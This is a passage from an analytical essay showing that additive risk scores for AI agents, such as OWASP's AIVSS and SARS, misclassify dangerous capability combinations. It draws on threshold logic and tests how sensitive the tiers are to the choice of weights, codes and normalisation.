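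Y can still be dangerous. The same table lists persistence, context and opacity for attacks that tamper with an agent's memory, and Y has all three. If the flaw lets an attacker poison stored data, Y deserves the higher score. But Y gets the higher score whatever the flaw is, because the sum counts how many properties an agent has, regardless of which ones. At a CVSS score of 5.0, even four properties in full raise the score only to 6.9, so no set of four can lift the flaw to High.

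A defender of AIVSS could fairly reply that X should have a higher CVSS score than Y, because OWASP asks assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach, and X can reach more. X would need a CVSS score of about 5.7 to be High and about 6.4 to match Y, and a careful assessor might well score it that high. But then the danger would show up only in the CVSS score, and the sum of agent properties would still rank X below Y.

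### Mild traits add up

Sums also overrate agents with many mild traits, for the same reason that they underrate agents with a few extreme ones. Each of Agent Z's ten properties, for example, is limited in some way and scores 0.5. A reviewer would probably find the list reassuring, but the scores add up to 5, so Z gets the same score as Y and a higher one than X.

*Recursive Governance* calls one version of this the dominance problem. The paper's simplest score multiplies an agent's impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5), then adds points for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. In the paper's simulated bank, an agent that only indexes logs and documents has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. It scores 2 + 30 = 32, which is higher than the 29 for the agent that values the bank's collateral.

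To fix this, the paper caps the tool points at 20 and gives them 40% of the weight. The indexer now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 and drops into the lowest tier, which runs up to 15.2. The collateral agent scores 15.8 and lands in the middle tier, so these two agents are now in a sensible order.

However, four tools for wire transfers also reach the 20-point cap, so they count the same as 60 tools for reading logs. Tool points can add at most 8 to the final score, so tools alone can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier. The paper presents this limit as protection against inflated tool counts, but it applies to dangerous tools as well.

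An agent with wire-transfer tools should get a high impact rating. But if a person approves each of its actions, its autonomy rating is 1, and even with an impact of 9 it scores 5.4 + 8 = 13.4. That keeps it in the lowest tier, where validation doesn't include the prompt-injection tests that top-tier agents have to pass. The low autonomy rating offsets everything else about the agent, and relying on it is safe only as long as the approver reads each action before approving it.

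### Fair trades

Compensation is sometimes right. Suppose one purchasing agent can spend €500 a day from one account and €200 from another, and a second agent has the same limits the other way round. Either agent could waste €700 a day, so if the company doesn't care which account the money comes from, they should get the same score. The factors are substitutes because an increase in either one adds a known amount of the same kind of harm. The handbook likewise accepts compensation for purely economic indicators.

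Designers could test for this by writing out each trade before adding the scores. "We would accept another €100 on this account for €100 less on that one" sounds reasonable, but few people would agree to "We would accept a fully deceptive model if it were much cheaper to run." Most agent scores contain some trades of each kind, so the objection to compensation applies to particular pairs of factors, not to addition itself.

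### Publishing the spread

Another reply is to keep the average and report how unevenly the risk is distributed. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do this for single actions by an agent. They score an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in each context where the dimension applies, and take a weighted average. They then calculate the variance, σ², which is the weighted average of the squared distances between the ratings and their mean. For easier reading they also offer a concentration coefficient:

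C = 200 × σ

The standard deviation σ of ratings between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so C runs from 0, when all the ratings are equal, to 100, when half the weight is on ratings of 0 and half on ratings of 1. An agent with a low average and low variance needs light monitoring at most. If the average is low but the variance is high, one or two ratings account for most of the risk, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of those.

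With equal weights, the coefficient C is 0 for Z and 100 for Y, so it separates two agents that AIVSS scores identically. X averages only 0.3 but has a C of 92, a sign that its Medium score hides something. Assessors already have the ratings, so calculating C takes almost no extra work.

But the spread doesn't depend on which properties are rated high. An agent with any three of the ten properties in full and none of the others has the same average and the same C as X, and there are 120 such combinations. Some of those agents are far less worrying than one that can act freely on live systems.

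A reassuring outlier also raises variance as much as an alarming one. An agent that scores 1 on one factor and 0.44 on nine others has an average of 0.5 and a C of 33. An agent that scores 0 on one factor and 0.56 on nine others has the same average and C, although the first has one extreme danger and the second has one exceptional strength. This is less of a problem when the average is very low, because a large outlier can then only be a high one. Variance could easily mislead reviewers in the middle of the scale, where they most need help.

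Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample cut-offs for the average, with automatic approval below 30 out of 100, but none for the variance. An action with the worst possible rating on one of four equally weighted dimensions, and zeros on the rest, has an average of 25 and a C of 87. It would be approved automatically under the cut-offs, even though the advice on variance is to send it to a reviewer. An organisation could resolve the conflict by having AURA flag high-variance cases for a human, but it would have to choose the variance cut-off itself.

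In AURA's worked example, a web agent is about to submit a user's personal data to create an account on an untrusted site. The average is 58 and the variance is 0.07, which makes C about 53. AURA also names the highest-rated dimensions, led by consent at 0.80. The agent pauses, asks the user to confirm which email address to use, and checks the user's identity if nobody has verified it. A reviewer who saw only the 58 and the 53 would know that the ratings were uneven, but would need the consent rating to know what to ask the user.

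## Could better weights catch every dangerous combination?

For some ordinary policies, no choice of weights and cut-off puts every combination of capabilities in the right tier. Adjusting the weights or the cut-off can move any one dangerous agent out of a low tier, but each adjustment moves other agents too.

### Policies as lists

The argument is easiest to follow if each capability is either present or absent and there are only two tiers, high risk and everything else. A tier rule is then a list of the combinations that count as high risk.

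A sensible rule is also monotone, meaning that adding a capability never lowers an agent's tier. Pawelski (2024), in *Counting and generating monotone Boolean functions*, defines this for profiles of 0s and 1s: if no entry in profile x is larger than the matching entry in profile y, then f(x) ≤ f(y). Here f is 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise. With a monotone rule, designers only have to write down the smallest dangerous combinations. If private data plus outbound messaging is high risk, so is an agent that has both and a calculator as well. (Human approval should lower the tier, so a monotone rule has to list "acts without approval" as the capability.)

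A sum reproduces a rule if the weights of an agent's capabilities add up to at least the cut-off in every case where the rule makes the agent high risk, and in no other case. The second condition is needed because a cut-off of zero catches every dangerous combination but also every harmless one.

### What a sum can do

A weighted sum can always reproduce a rule with one dangerous combination. Each capability in the combination gets a weight of 1, and the cut-off is the number of capabilities in it. Every other capability gets a weight of 0, unless it is dangerous by itself, in which case its weight equals the cut-off.

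Additive weights can also catch dangerous pairs that share a capability. Suppose untrusted input is dangerous with either outbound messaging or payment authority, but messaging and payments are safe together. A weight of 2 for untrusted input and 1 for each of the others, with a cut-off of 3, classifies every combination correctly.

A weighted sum can even handle vetoes. Freixas, Freixas and Kurz (2016), in *Characterization of threshold functions*, use the example of the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can block it. A sum reproduces this rule if each permanent member has a weight of 7, each other member has a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 39. All five permanent members plus four others total exactly 39, while everyone except one permanent member totals only 38. A scheme could use the same method for a capability,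 such as network access, that all the others need in order to be dangerous.

In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, Ersek Uyanık (2023) checked all 20 monotone rules for up to three capabilities and found that a sum can reproduce every one. With four capabilities, a sum can't reproduce some monotone rules.

### Four inequalities

Suppose a company's policy says that an agent with private data and outbound messaging is high risk, because it could leak the data. An agent with untrusted input and payment authority is also high risk, because a stranger's text could trigger a payment. An agent with private data and untrusted input is not high risk, because it has no way to send the data out. An agent with outbound messaging and payment authority is not high risk either, because it takes instructions only from staff and has nothing confidential to leak.

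Call the weights D (private data), O (outbound messaging), U (untrusted input) and P (payment authority), and the cut-off c. The policy requires

D + O ≥ c

U + P ≥ c

D + U < c

O + P < c

Adding the two inequalities for the dangerous pairs gives D + O + U + P ≥ 2c. Adding the two for the safe pairs gives D + O + U + P < 2c. They can't both be true, so no weights classify all four pairs correctly.

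The proof doesn't assume the weights are positive or whole numbers. Extra factors don't help if all four agents have the same ratings on them, because those factors add the same amount to every score. The proof also holds however the company classifies the two remaining pairs, private data with payments and untrusted input with messaging.

A company can still catch both dangerous pairs if it accepts false alarms. Suppose it considers the two remaining pairs safe as well. Catching both dangerous pairs requires the four weights to add up to at least 2c, so any way of splitting the four capabilities into two pairs leaves at least one pair at or above the cut-off. There are two other ways to split them, so at least two safe pairs are rated high risk. Weights of 3 for messaging, 2 each for untrusted input and payments, and 1 for private data, with a cut-off of 4, achieve that minimum. The false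 alarms are messaging with payments and messaging with untrusted input. A cautious company might accept this, though it would be applying its strictest controls to agents that its own policy considers safe.

The same contradiction appears in ordinary rules, so it doesn't depend on how one company classifies these pairs. In Ersek Uyanık's example, students pass if they get at least 12 out of 20 in one literary subject (French or English) and one scientific subject (maths or physics). No weights on the four exams reproduce that rule. A security policy can easily take the same form, rating an agent high risk if attackers have a way in (web pages or incoming mail) and the agent has a way to do damage (messages or payments).

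In the security case, designers can make an additive score work by merging web pages and mail into one factor, "reads text from strangers". That leaves two dangerous pairs that share a factor. If the shared factor has a weight of 2 and the other two have weights of 1, both dangerous pairs score higher than the remaining pair. Merging doesn't work for the company's policy on leaks and payments, because each of its four capabilities is dangerous in combination with a different one.

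### More tiers, fewer capabilities

Most real schemes have three or four tiers, and one set of weights has to work for all the cut-offs. Such a set may not exist, even with only three capabilities. Suppose an agent with only private data is Medium, while one with only untrusted input is Low. Private data must then have the larger weight. Suppose also that adding payment authority to both agents makes the one with untrusted input High, since strangers can try to trigger payments, but leaves the one with private data at Medium. Untrusted input must then have the larger weight, so no set of weights can give all four ratings.

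An additive score could reproduce either the Low-to-Medium boundary or the Medium-to-High boundary, but not both, because the two boundaries need different weights and the score has only one set.

### Trading capabilities

Swapping capabilities between the two high-risk agents shows why the four inequalities can't all hold. One agent has private data and messaging, and the other has untrusted input and payments. If we swap the first agent's messaging for the second's untrusted input, the two scores still add up to the same total, because the agents have the same capabilities between them. If both scores were at or above the cut-off before the swap, they can't both be below it afterwards. But the policy classifies both agents as safe after the swap, which requires both scores to be below the cut-off.

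The same reasoning applies to trades among any number of agents. If some trade turns a group of high-risk agents into a group with no high-risk agents, no choice of weights can reproduce the rule. The harder half of the theorem is that suitable weights exist whenever no such trade is possible.

This result comes from threshold logic, the study of switches that turn on when their weighted inputs reach a cut-off. It goes back to two papers from a 1961 symposium, Elgot's *Truth functions realizable by single threshold organs* and Chow's *On the characterization of threshold functions*. Tagawa's *Sufficient conditions for switching functions to be threshold ones and their applications* (1975) defines a rule as summable if some number of profiles that it accepts add up, factor by factor, to the same totals as an equal number that it rejects. A weighted sum with a cut-off can reproduce a rule if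 and only if the rule is not summable, a condition known as asummability.

Alan Taylor and William Zwicker later restated the condition for voting, with coalitions as the profiles and exchanges of voters as the trades, and called it trade robustness. Freixas and colleagues apply it to amendments to the Canadian constitution, which need the approval of seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population among them. In the old census they use, Ontario has 34% of the population, Quebec 29%, and the other eight provinces 37% in total. Suppose two winning coalitions each have one big province and six small ones, and the first trades two of its small provinces for the second's big one. The first coalition now has only six provinces, and the second has all eight small provinces but only 37% of the population. Both now lose, so no set of weights on the provinces can reproduce the amendment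 rule.

Designers don't have to check every possible trade. With up to five capabilities, Freixas and colleagues' results imply that designers need to check only one-for-one swaps between two agents. With up to eight, Tagawa reports that checking trades between two agents is enough, as long as uneven trades like the Canadian example are included. With more than eight, designers may also need to check trades among three or more agents.

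A computer can also search for the weights directly. Ersek Uyanık writes one inequality for each smallest combination that the rule accepts and one for each largest combination that it rejects, then uses linear programming to look for weights that leave a gap between the two groups' scores. If the widest possible gap is zero, no weights can reproduce the rule. With six factors, this takes about a second per rule, so a committee could run the test before debating weights.

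### How many rules fit a sum?

Ersek Uyanık applied the test to every monotone rule on up to six factors, treating rules that differ only in their labels as one case.

| Capabilities | Monotone rules | Rules that fit a sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 168 | 150 | 89% |
| 5 | 7,581 | 3,287 | 43% |
| 6 | 7,828,354 | 244,158 | 3% |

Older counts confirm the numbers in the two middle columns. Pawelski lists the Dedekind numbers, which count monotone rules, for up to nine factors. The numbers of rules that fit a sum appear in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) entry *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, which continues to seven factors. At seven factors, 66,291,591 of about 2.4 trillion rules fit a sum, or roughly one in 36,000.

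The match isn't obvious from the entry's title, which doesn't mention monotone rules. The entry counts classes of rules that fit a sum, including rules with negative weights. Two rules are in the same class if reversing some inputs turns one into the other, for example by recording "lacks payment authority" instead of "has payment authority". Reversing an input with a negative weight makes the weight positive, so every class contains at least one monotone rule.

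A class can't contain two monotone rules. If a monotone rule depends on an input, reversing that input makes the rule decrease where it used to increase, as Biswas and Sarkar (2025) show in *Counting Unate and Monotone Boolean Functions Under Restrictions of Balancedness and Non-Degeneracy*. If the rule doesn't depend on the input, reversing it changes nothing. Each class therefore contains exactly one monotone rule, so the number of classes equals the number of monotone rules.

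The 3% figure is only weak evidence against additive scores, because it gives every possible rule equal weight and nobody would write most of the possible rules on six capabilities. One of Ersek Uyanık's examples lists nine minimal combinations (one pair, seven triples and one set of four) with no obvious pattern. Many of the rules also differ only in which capability has which label. Counting each group of such rules once raises the share to 7%, which is still low but no more informative about real policies.

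The failures with four capabilities are more worrying because the policies are short. All 18 list only two, three or four dangerous pairs, and all contain the contradiction from the four inequalities. Counting only policies with exactly two dangerous pairs gives a designer a better guide. With six capabilities there are 105 such policies, and in 45 of them the two pairs share no capability, so no additive score works. With ten capabilities, the number in OWASP's AIVSS, 630 of 990 fail.

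### Multiplying and rescaling

Some designers multiply the ratings so that dangerous capabilities reinforce each other, but a sum can sort agents into the same tiers. Multiplying positive ratings puts agents in the same order as adding their logarithms, so a cut-off on the product is equivalent to the logarithm of that cut-off on the sum. For Gamut's score, logarithms to base 3 turn the ratings 1, 2 and 3 into 0, about 0.63 and 1, and the boundaries of 9 and 37 into 2 and about 3.29. Adding the converted ratings would put every agent in the same band as Gamut does.

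The product grows faster than a sum of the original ratings when several are high, but this only changes how much each step on a scale counts. Multiplying can't score autonomy as more dangerous with broad access than with another factor at the same rating, which a policy about combinations needs to do.

Replacing each rating with a better-chosen number of points doesn't help either. Suppose each factor contributes any number of points when it is present and any other number when it is absent. In the company's policy, each capability is present in one of the two dangerous agents and absent from the other, and the same is true of the two safe agents. The two dangerous agents' scores therefore add up to the same total as the two safe agents' scores, whatever the points are, and the same contradiction follows. The proof also covers graded scales, with a high and a low rating in place of "present"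 and "absent".

This rules out many apparent improvements, such as squaring the ratings before adding them. Transforming the final total, for example by taking its square root or converting it to a scale from 0 to 10, doesn't help either, because it keeps the agents in the same order and only moves the cut-off. AIVSS multiplies the sum of an agent's ten properties by other quantities, but for a given flaw, threat level and set of defences, the score depends on the agent only through that sum. A cut-off on the score is then a cut-off on the sum, so the proof applies.

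A weighted sum can reproduce the effect of a zero rating in a product, even though 0 has no logarithm. A single zero makes the whole product 0, so it acts as a veto. A large enough weight in a sum can have the same effect, as in the Security Council. Zeros produce a result that a sum can't match only when a formula contains several products, each of which can drop to zero separately.

### Formulas that can handle both pairs

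The company's policy needs just such a formula. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, it can calculate

D × O + U × P

where the letters now stand for the ratings, and set the cut-off at 1. Each product is 1 only if the agent has both members of a dangerous pair. The formula gives the right tier for all 16 possible agents.

Designers who want to keep their additive score can add such products to it as joint terms. For example, each capability could be worth one point, with an extra point for each dangerous pair and a cut-off of 3. *The simplest possible model with criteria interactions* (Pirlot, 2017) shows that the extra term can also be a penalty. A rule that requires one capability from each of two groups can use either a bonus for every pair that crosses the groups or a deduction for two capabilities from the same group. Both versions sort every agent identically, so a positive joint term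 doesn't prove that two capabilities make each other more dangerous.

According to Ersek Uyanık, a sum with joint terms for pairs of capabilities can represent every monotone rule on up to five capabilities and 98% of those on six. The remaining rules on six need terms for three capabilities at once. Adding joint terms also means justifying more numbers. If the weights and joint terms have to add up to 1, a plain sum of ten factors leaves nine values to choose, while a sum with terms for all the pairs leaves 54. A designer can set most of the joint terms to zero, but then has to decide which pairs matter, a decision that using weights was supposed to make unnecessary.

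The other solution is to use several rules side by side. In Canada, an amendment has to pass one rule for the number of provinces and another for their population. Freixas and colleagues note that any monotone rule can be split into weighted rules that must all be met, although some need many of them. The security policy needs only two scores, one for ways in and one for ways to do damage, and an agent is high risk if both are at least 1. The company's policy is easier to express as rules where meeting any one is enough, which is how the company first wrote it, without weights. Under it, an agent is high risk if it has private data and outbound messaging, or if it has untrusted input and payment authority.

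## How much does the tier depend on the scale and the weights?

Even when a weighted sum can reproduce a company's policy, the designers still have to turn words such as "low" and "high" into numbers and choose the weights. Some agents stay in the same tier under every reasonable choice, but the inbox cleaner doesn't, because its SARS score of 7.2 is just above the cut-off for High.

### Numbers for words

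Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, meaning the levels have an order but no known distances between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may have beaten the runner-up by a second or by an hour. Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Adding up ratings treats them as if they were on an interval scale too.

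Suppose an assessor rates one agent high on autonomy and low on access, and another medium on both. The designers weight the two factors equally and need numbers for low, medium and high.

| Codes for low, medium, high | Total for (high, low) | Total for (medium, medium) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

All three sets of codes keep the levels in the right order, and nothing in the ratings favours one set over another. Yet the agents tie only under the first set. With codes of 1, 2 and 4, the (high, low) agent scores higher, and a cut-off of 5 puts only that agent under the strict controls. With codes of 1, 3 and 4, the (medium, medium) agent scores higher, and a cut-off of 6 puts only that agent under them.

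So choosing the codes means making a judgement about harm. If medium autonomy means acting freely in a sandbox and high autonomy means acting freely on live systems, the step from medium to high probably matters more, and 1, 2, 4 is a better choice than 1, 2, 3. Designers who use 1, 2, 3 are also judging harm, because they treat the two steps as equally large.

Some comparisons between agents have the same result whatever codes are used. When the weights are equal and every factor uses the same codes, a reviewer can identify these comparisons by sorting each agent's ratings from highest to lowest. If one agent's rating is at least as high as the other's at every position, its total is never lower. With two factors and three levels, recoding can reverse only the pair in the table. With ten factors, there are 66 possible mixes of highs, mediums and lows, which make 2,145 pairs, and recoding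 can reverse 495 of them (23%).

### Is "partial" half of "full"?

AIVSS codes its three levels as 0, 0.5 and 1. OWASP warns that the final scores are "not interval data", because the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same difference in real harm as the gap between 9 and 10. It therefore tells teams not to average them.

The same objection applies to adding the ten factor ratings, because an average is a sum divided by the number of items. The ratings start out as the labels "none", "partial" and "full". For memory, "partial" means that the agent remembers one session and "full" means that it remembers across sessions. The rubric gives no reason to think that remembering one session is half as dangerous as remembering across sessions, or exactly as dangerous as having a short list of approved tools, which also gets 0.5.

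Counting "partial" as 0.5 is a convention, but it can change an agent's severity band, and OWASP tells users to go by bands rather than decimals. In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the agent has six properties in full and three in part. The ratings add up to 7.5 and the final score is 8.9, which is High. If "partial" counted as 0.6, the ratings would add up to 7.8, the uplift would be 4.2 × 0.78 × 0.97, or about 3.2, and the score would round to 9.0, which is Critical. Any value from about 0.58 upwards would make the rating Critical.

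The tie between Agent Y, which had five properties in full, and Agent Z, which had ten in part, also depends on the value given to "partial". If "partial" counted as 0.25, Z's sum would drop from 5 to 2.5 and its score from 7.4 to 6.2. Z would then be Medium and rank below Agent X, the operations agent with free access to live systems. A reviewer who found Z's many restrictions reassuring would probably prefer the lower value.

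### Factors with real units

Some factors come in real units, such as euros a day. Designers have to put these on a common scale before adding them, a step called normalisation. The OECD handbook describes nine methods. The most common one, according to Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, is min-max normalisation:

x = (X − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

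Suppose a company has three purchasing agents that can spend €100, €1,000 and €10,000 a day. Min-max normalisation gives them scores of 0, 0.09 and 1. If the company instead ranks them and spaces the ranks evenly, they get 0, 0.5 and 1. The change of method moves the middle agent from near the bottom of the scale to halfway up.

If the company then adds an agent with a limit of €100,000, min-max normalisation lowers the €10,000 agent's score from 1 to 0.10, although nothing about that agent has changed. That may be acceptable when ranking countries, but not when sorting agents into tiers. Standardisation, another common method, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. It has the same problem, and Paruolo and colleagues note that it makes scores hard to compare from year to year if the average and spread change. Designers need fixed reference points for sorting. They could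 set 1 at the daily limit that would cause a serious loss.

The weights also depend on the units, even after normalisation. Munda and Nardo show this with an index in which economic output can offset a loss of protected species. When the analyst switches from total output to output per person, the weight has to change to preserve the trade-off. The same happens if a company stretches its spending scale so that 1 means €100,000 instead of €10,000. A €1,000 limit then falls from a tenth of the scale to a hundredth. If the company had decided that €1,000 of spending was worth one step of memory, it now has to multiply the weight on spending by ten. Otherwise it changes its policy, perhaps without noticing.

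### Missing ratings

An assessor often can't rate every factor, for instance because a vendor won't say what its agent stores. Many scoring systems fill the gap with a default from the middle of the scale. The developer of one public agent-rating service reported that about 98% of the ratings for its 974,000 agents were estimates based on a default of 2.5, and that 84.6% of the agents scored between 2.0 and 2.9. This clustering is expected, because an average made up almost entirely of 2.5s will be close to 2.5. The 84.6% figure may not be exact, since the developer's breakdown shows no agents below 2.0, yet the same post gives a score of 1.64 to every agent from one platform.

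The developer's solution was to leave out missing factors and share their weight among the rest. This better reflects how little the service knows, but it still fills the gap with a guess, because leaving a factor out gives the same score as assuming that its rating equals the agent's average on the other factors. For example, if the inbox cleaner had no rating for chain amplification, its other four factors would give it a score of 15.5 / 2.1, or 7.4.

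Whether such a guess is reasonable depends on why the rating is missing. The handbook distinguishes values missing at random from values whose absence depends on the value itself, as when people with high incomes are less likely to report them. Most methods for filling gaps assume the first kind, and no statistical test can detect the second. Missing agent ratings are probably often of the second kind, since a vendor whose agent keeps poor logs has a reason not to answer questions about logging.

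The handbook recommends filling a gap with several plausible values instead of one, so that the uncertainty remains visible. For tiers, the lowest and highest possible ratings are a good place to start. The inbox cleaner would score 5.7 (Medium) with a chain amplification rating of 0 and 8.0 (High) with a rating of 3, so the assessor should find out the actual rating before assigning a tier. If both extremes gave the same tier, the assessor could assign it without knowing the rating.

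### Equal weights and double counting

Designers who can't justify different weights often make them all equal. The handbook points out that this is still a weighting, and that it may disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designers divide up the subject. In AIVSS, unpredictability and opacity are separate factors, so together they make up 20% of the total, while everything the agent can do with tools makes up 10%. If OWASP split tools into reading, writing and paying, and still weighted every factor equally, there would be twelve factors and tools would make up 25%.

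Splitting a factor can count the same thing twice, and so can including two factors that nearly always go together. According to the handbook, if two factors measure the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights. Some designers look for highly correlated factors and reduce their weights.

But a high correlation doesn't prove double counting. In the handbook's example, an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they could reasonably count as two aspects of adoption. Access to private mail and the ability to send messages are probably correlated too, since most mail assistants have both, but they are different dangers, and removing either one makes a leak much harder. The correlation doesn't show what each factor adds to the harm, so the designers have to assess that separately.

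SARS gives lower weights to data gravity and irreversibility, the two factors that overlap with CVSS. Hossain and colleagues say this avoids double counting. But the SARS sum doesn't include the CVSS score, so it counts each of these factors only once, with or without the lower weights.

### A weight is not a factor's importance

Committees often set weights by giving each expert, say, 100 tokens to divide among the factors, with more going to those that seem more important. Munda and Nardo argue that this is a mistake in any additive score. The weights in such a score act as exchange rates between factors, so they depend on the units and range of each scale, while a factor's importance doesn't depend on how people measure it. Experts can agree that spending power is more important than memory without knowing whether the spending scale stops at €10,000 or €100,000, but they need to know the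 limit to set a correct weight.

Munda and Nardo accept only one method for setting weights in a sum, which is to ask experts directly about trade-offs. The designers describe two agents that differ on only two factors, then adjust one rating until the experts consider the agents equally risky. This gives the ratio of the two factors' weights. With five factors, four such comparisons and a chosen total are enough to determine all the weights. The method requires interval scales and ratings without uncertainty. With ordinal ratings, it fails if an expert answers "one and a half steps", because nobody has defined half a step.

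Even correct exchange rates don't show which factors drive the scores in practice. For that, Paruolo and colleagues use the correlation ratio, a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For factor i and score y, it is

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

To calculate Sᵢ for a set of agents, an analyst groups them by their rating on factor i and finds the average score in each group. Sᵢ is the variance of those averages, counting each group in proportion to its size, divided by the variance of all the scores. It is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if the rating on factor i completely determines the score.

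Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the measure with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1. Publications then have a correlation ratio of 7/9, or 78%, and the other two have 1/9 each, or 11%. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these two, but the ratios of uncorrelated factors in a sum must add to 100%.) Now suppose all three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration then have ratios of 66% each, and publications only 23%. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, despite the equal weights.

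Real rankings show similar gaps. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo examined the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking of universities. After they rescaled the ratios to add up to 100%, recruiters' opinions had 24% of the influence despite a weight of 10%, and the number of staff per student had only 9% despite a weight of 20%. Paruolo and colleagues studied six well-known indices and found that, in most cases, no set of positive weights would give the factors their stated importance, because the factors were too closely correlated.

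Agent scores can have the same problem. In the first seven of OWASP's ten worked examples, autonomy, awareness of context and opacity all get a full 1. These three factors add 3 points to every sum but explain none of the differences between the sums, which range from 7.5 to 9.5. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate dangerous flaws, so they aren't a fair sample of agents. Still, if a company's agents are all built on similar language models, several factors could easily hardly vary among them.

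The correlation ratio needs care when the purpose is to assign tiers. A factor with the same rating for every agent has no influence on a ranking, but it moves all the agents closer to a fixed cut-off. Some dangerous properties usually have little influence on the spread of scores because they are rare. If one agent in a thousand can copy itself to other machines, that factor has a variance of about 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for a property that half the agents have. With equal weights and no correlation, its influence is about 250 times smaller. The low ratio is better read as a warning that the score will do little to separate a self-copying agent from the rest than as evidence that self-copying is unimportant.

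### Changing the weights in SARS

Hossain and colleagues tested how much SARS depends on its five weights by making them equal. The score for the average profile of skills that poison an agent's memory fell from 6.65 to 6.59, and a skill called windows-control scored 8.0 under both weightings. They conclude that moderate changes to the weights leave the ranking stable, because the five factors tend to rise and fall together in malicious skills. This reasoning is sound, since weights matter less when factors are correlated.

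But the memory-poisoning profile would pass the test under any weighting. Four of its five average ratings lie between 2.00 and 2.11, and the other is 1.56, so its score always falls between 5.2 and 7.0. Averaging over many skills also hides uneven profiles, whose scores depend most on the weights.

The inbox cleaner has ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2. It also passes the equal-weights test, with a score of 7.3. But someone who thinks the number of people harmed should count for more might raise the weight on blast radius from 2 to 3. The weighted sum would then rise from 19.5 to 20.5 and the highest possible sum from 27 to 30, so the score would fall to 20.5 / 3, or 6.8, which is Medium. The tier changes once the weight passes about 2.55.

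The same change lowers windows-control from 8.0 to 7.5, a bigger drop that leaves its tier unchanged. A test that reports only how far scores move would therefore miss changes of tier. A small change in a score, including one caused by an assessor's error, can change the tier only when the score is near the edge of a band.

If each of the five weights is either 1.5 or 2, the two values that Hossain and colleagues use, the inbox cleaner is in the High tier under all 32 combinations. If each weight can be 1, 2 or 3, it is High under 187 of the 243 combinations (77%) and Medium under the rest. Small adjustments to the weights therefore don't change its tier, but an ordinary disagreement about whether one factor deserves three times the weight of another could.

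### Changing everything at once

The handbook recommends varying all the uncertain parts of an index together, rather than the weights alone. These include which indicators the index contains, how it fills gaps, and how it normalises, weights and aggregates the data. The procedure has six steps when adapted to tiers.

1. List the choices that a reasonable designer could have made differently.
2. Write down the defensible options for each choice before looking at any results.
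3. Combine the options in every possible way, or draw several thousand combinations at random if there are too many.
4. Recalculate each agent's score and tier for every combination.
5. For each agent, report the share of runs that put it in each tier.
6. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The choices have to be varied together because the effect of one can depend on another. For instance, changing a weight has more effect when the codes put the ratings further apart.

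This test holds the inbox cleaner's ratings fixed and varies the codes, the weights and the way the ratings are combined. The codes are the published ones (0, 1, 2, 3), a set with a larger last step (0, 1, 2, 4) or a set with a larger first step (0, 2, 3, 4). The weights are the published ones, equal ones, or the published ones with blast radius raised to 3. The ratings are combined with the usual weighted average, the geometric mean, which multiplies them, or the quadratic mean, which takes the square root of the average of their squares and so counts high ratings for more. Each version runs from 0 to 10 and keeps the cut-off for High at 7. That gives 27 runs, and the table shows how many of the three weightings give the inbox cleaner a High score for each pairing of codes and averaging method.

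| Codes | Geometric mean | Weighted average | Quadratic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The inbox cleaner is High in 16 of the 27 runs (59%) and Medium in the other 11, with scores from 5.2 to 8.2. A report should include that percentage, because "7.2, High" alone makes the tier look more certain than it is.

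The sixth step can also use the correlation ratio, with runs in place of agents. Grouping the 27 runs by their codes gives average scores of 7.1, 6.3 and 7.8. The variance of these three averages is 0.41, and the variance of all 27 scores is 0.64, so the codes account for 64% of the variation. The method of combining the ratings accounts for about a quarter and the weights for only 6%. The rest comes from interactions between the choices.

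These shares depend on the options tested, and a wider range of weights would give the weights a larger share. Designers who chose different codes might also have moved the cut-offs to match, though perhaps not in SARS, because its cut-offs are the same 4, 7 and 9 that AIVSS takes from CVSS. At least for this agent, the choice that Hossain and colleagues tested matters least.

Tarantola and Giachin Ricca (2011), in *Composite indicators of well-being*, suggest that in a good index, the scores depend very little on experts' subjective choices and most of the uncertainty comes from the data, where better research can reduce it. The inbox cleaner fails that standard because its ratings were the same in all 27 runs, so further investigation of the agent would not settle its tier.

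### Weights in the finance score

Aldridge and Krawciw let each institution choose the weights in the finance score, and their choice can determine whether a system reaches 2.5, the cut-off for the mandatory controls.

Consider a system with ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 1. With equal weights, it scores 10 / 4, or exactly 2.5. If w is the weight on the factor rated 1, the score is

3(1 − w) + w = 3 − 2w

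which is at least 2.5 whenever w is 0.25 or less. A bank that gives this factor 24% of the weight must install the controls, while a bank that gives it 26% need not, even if both run the same system.

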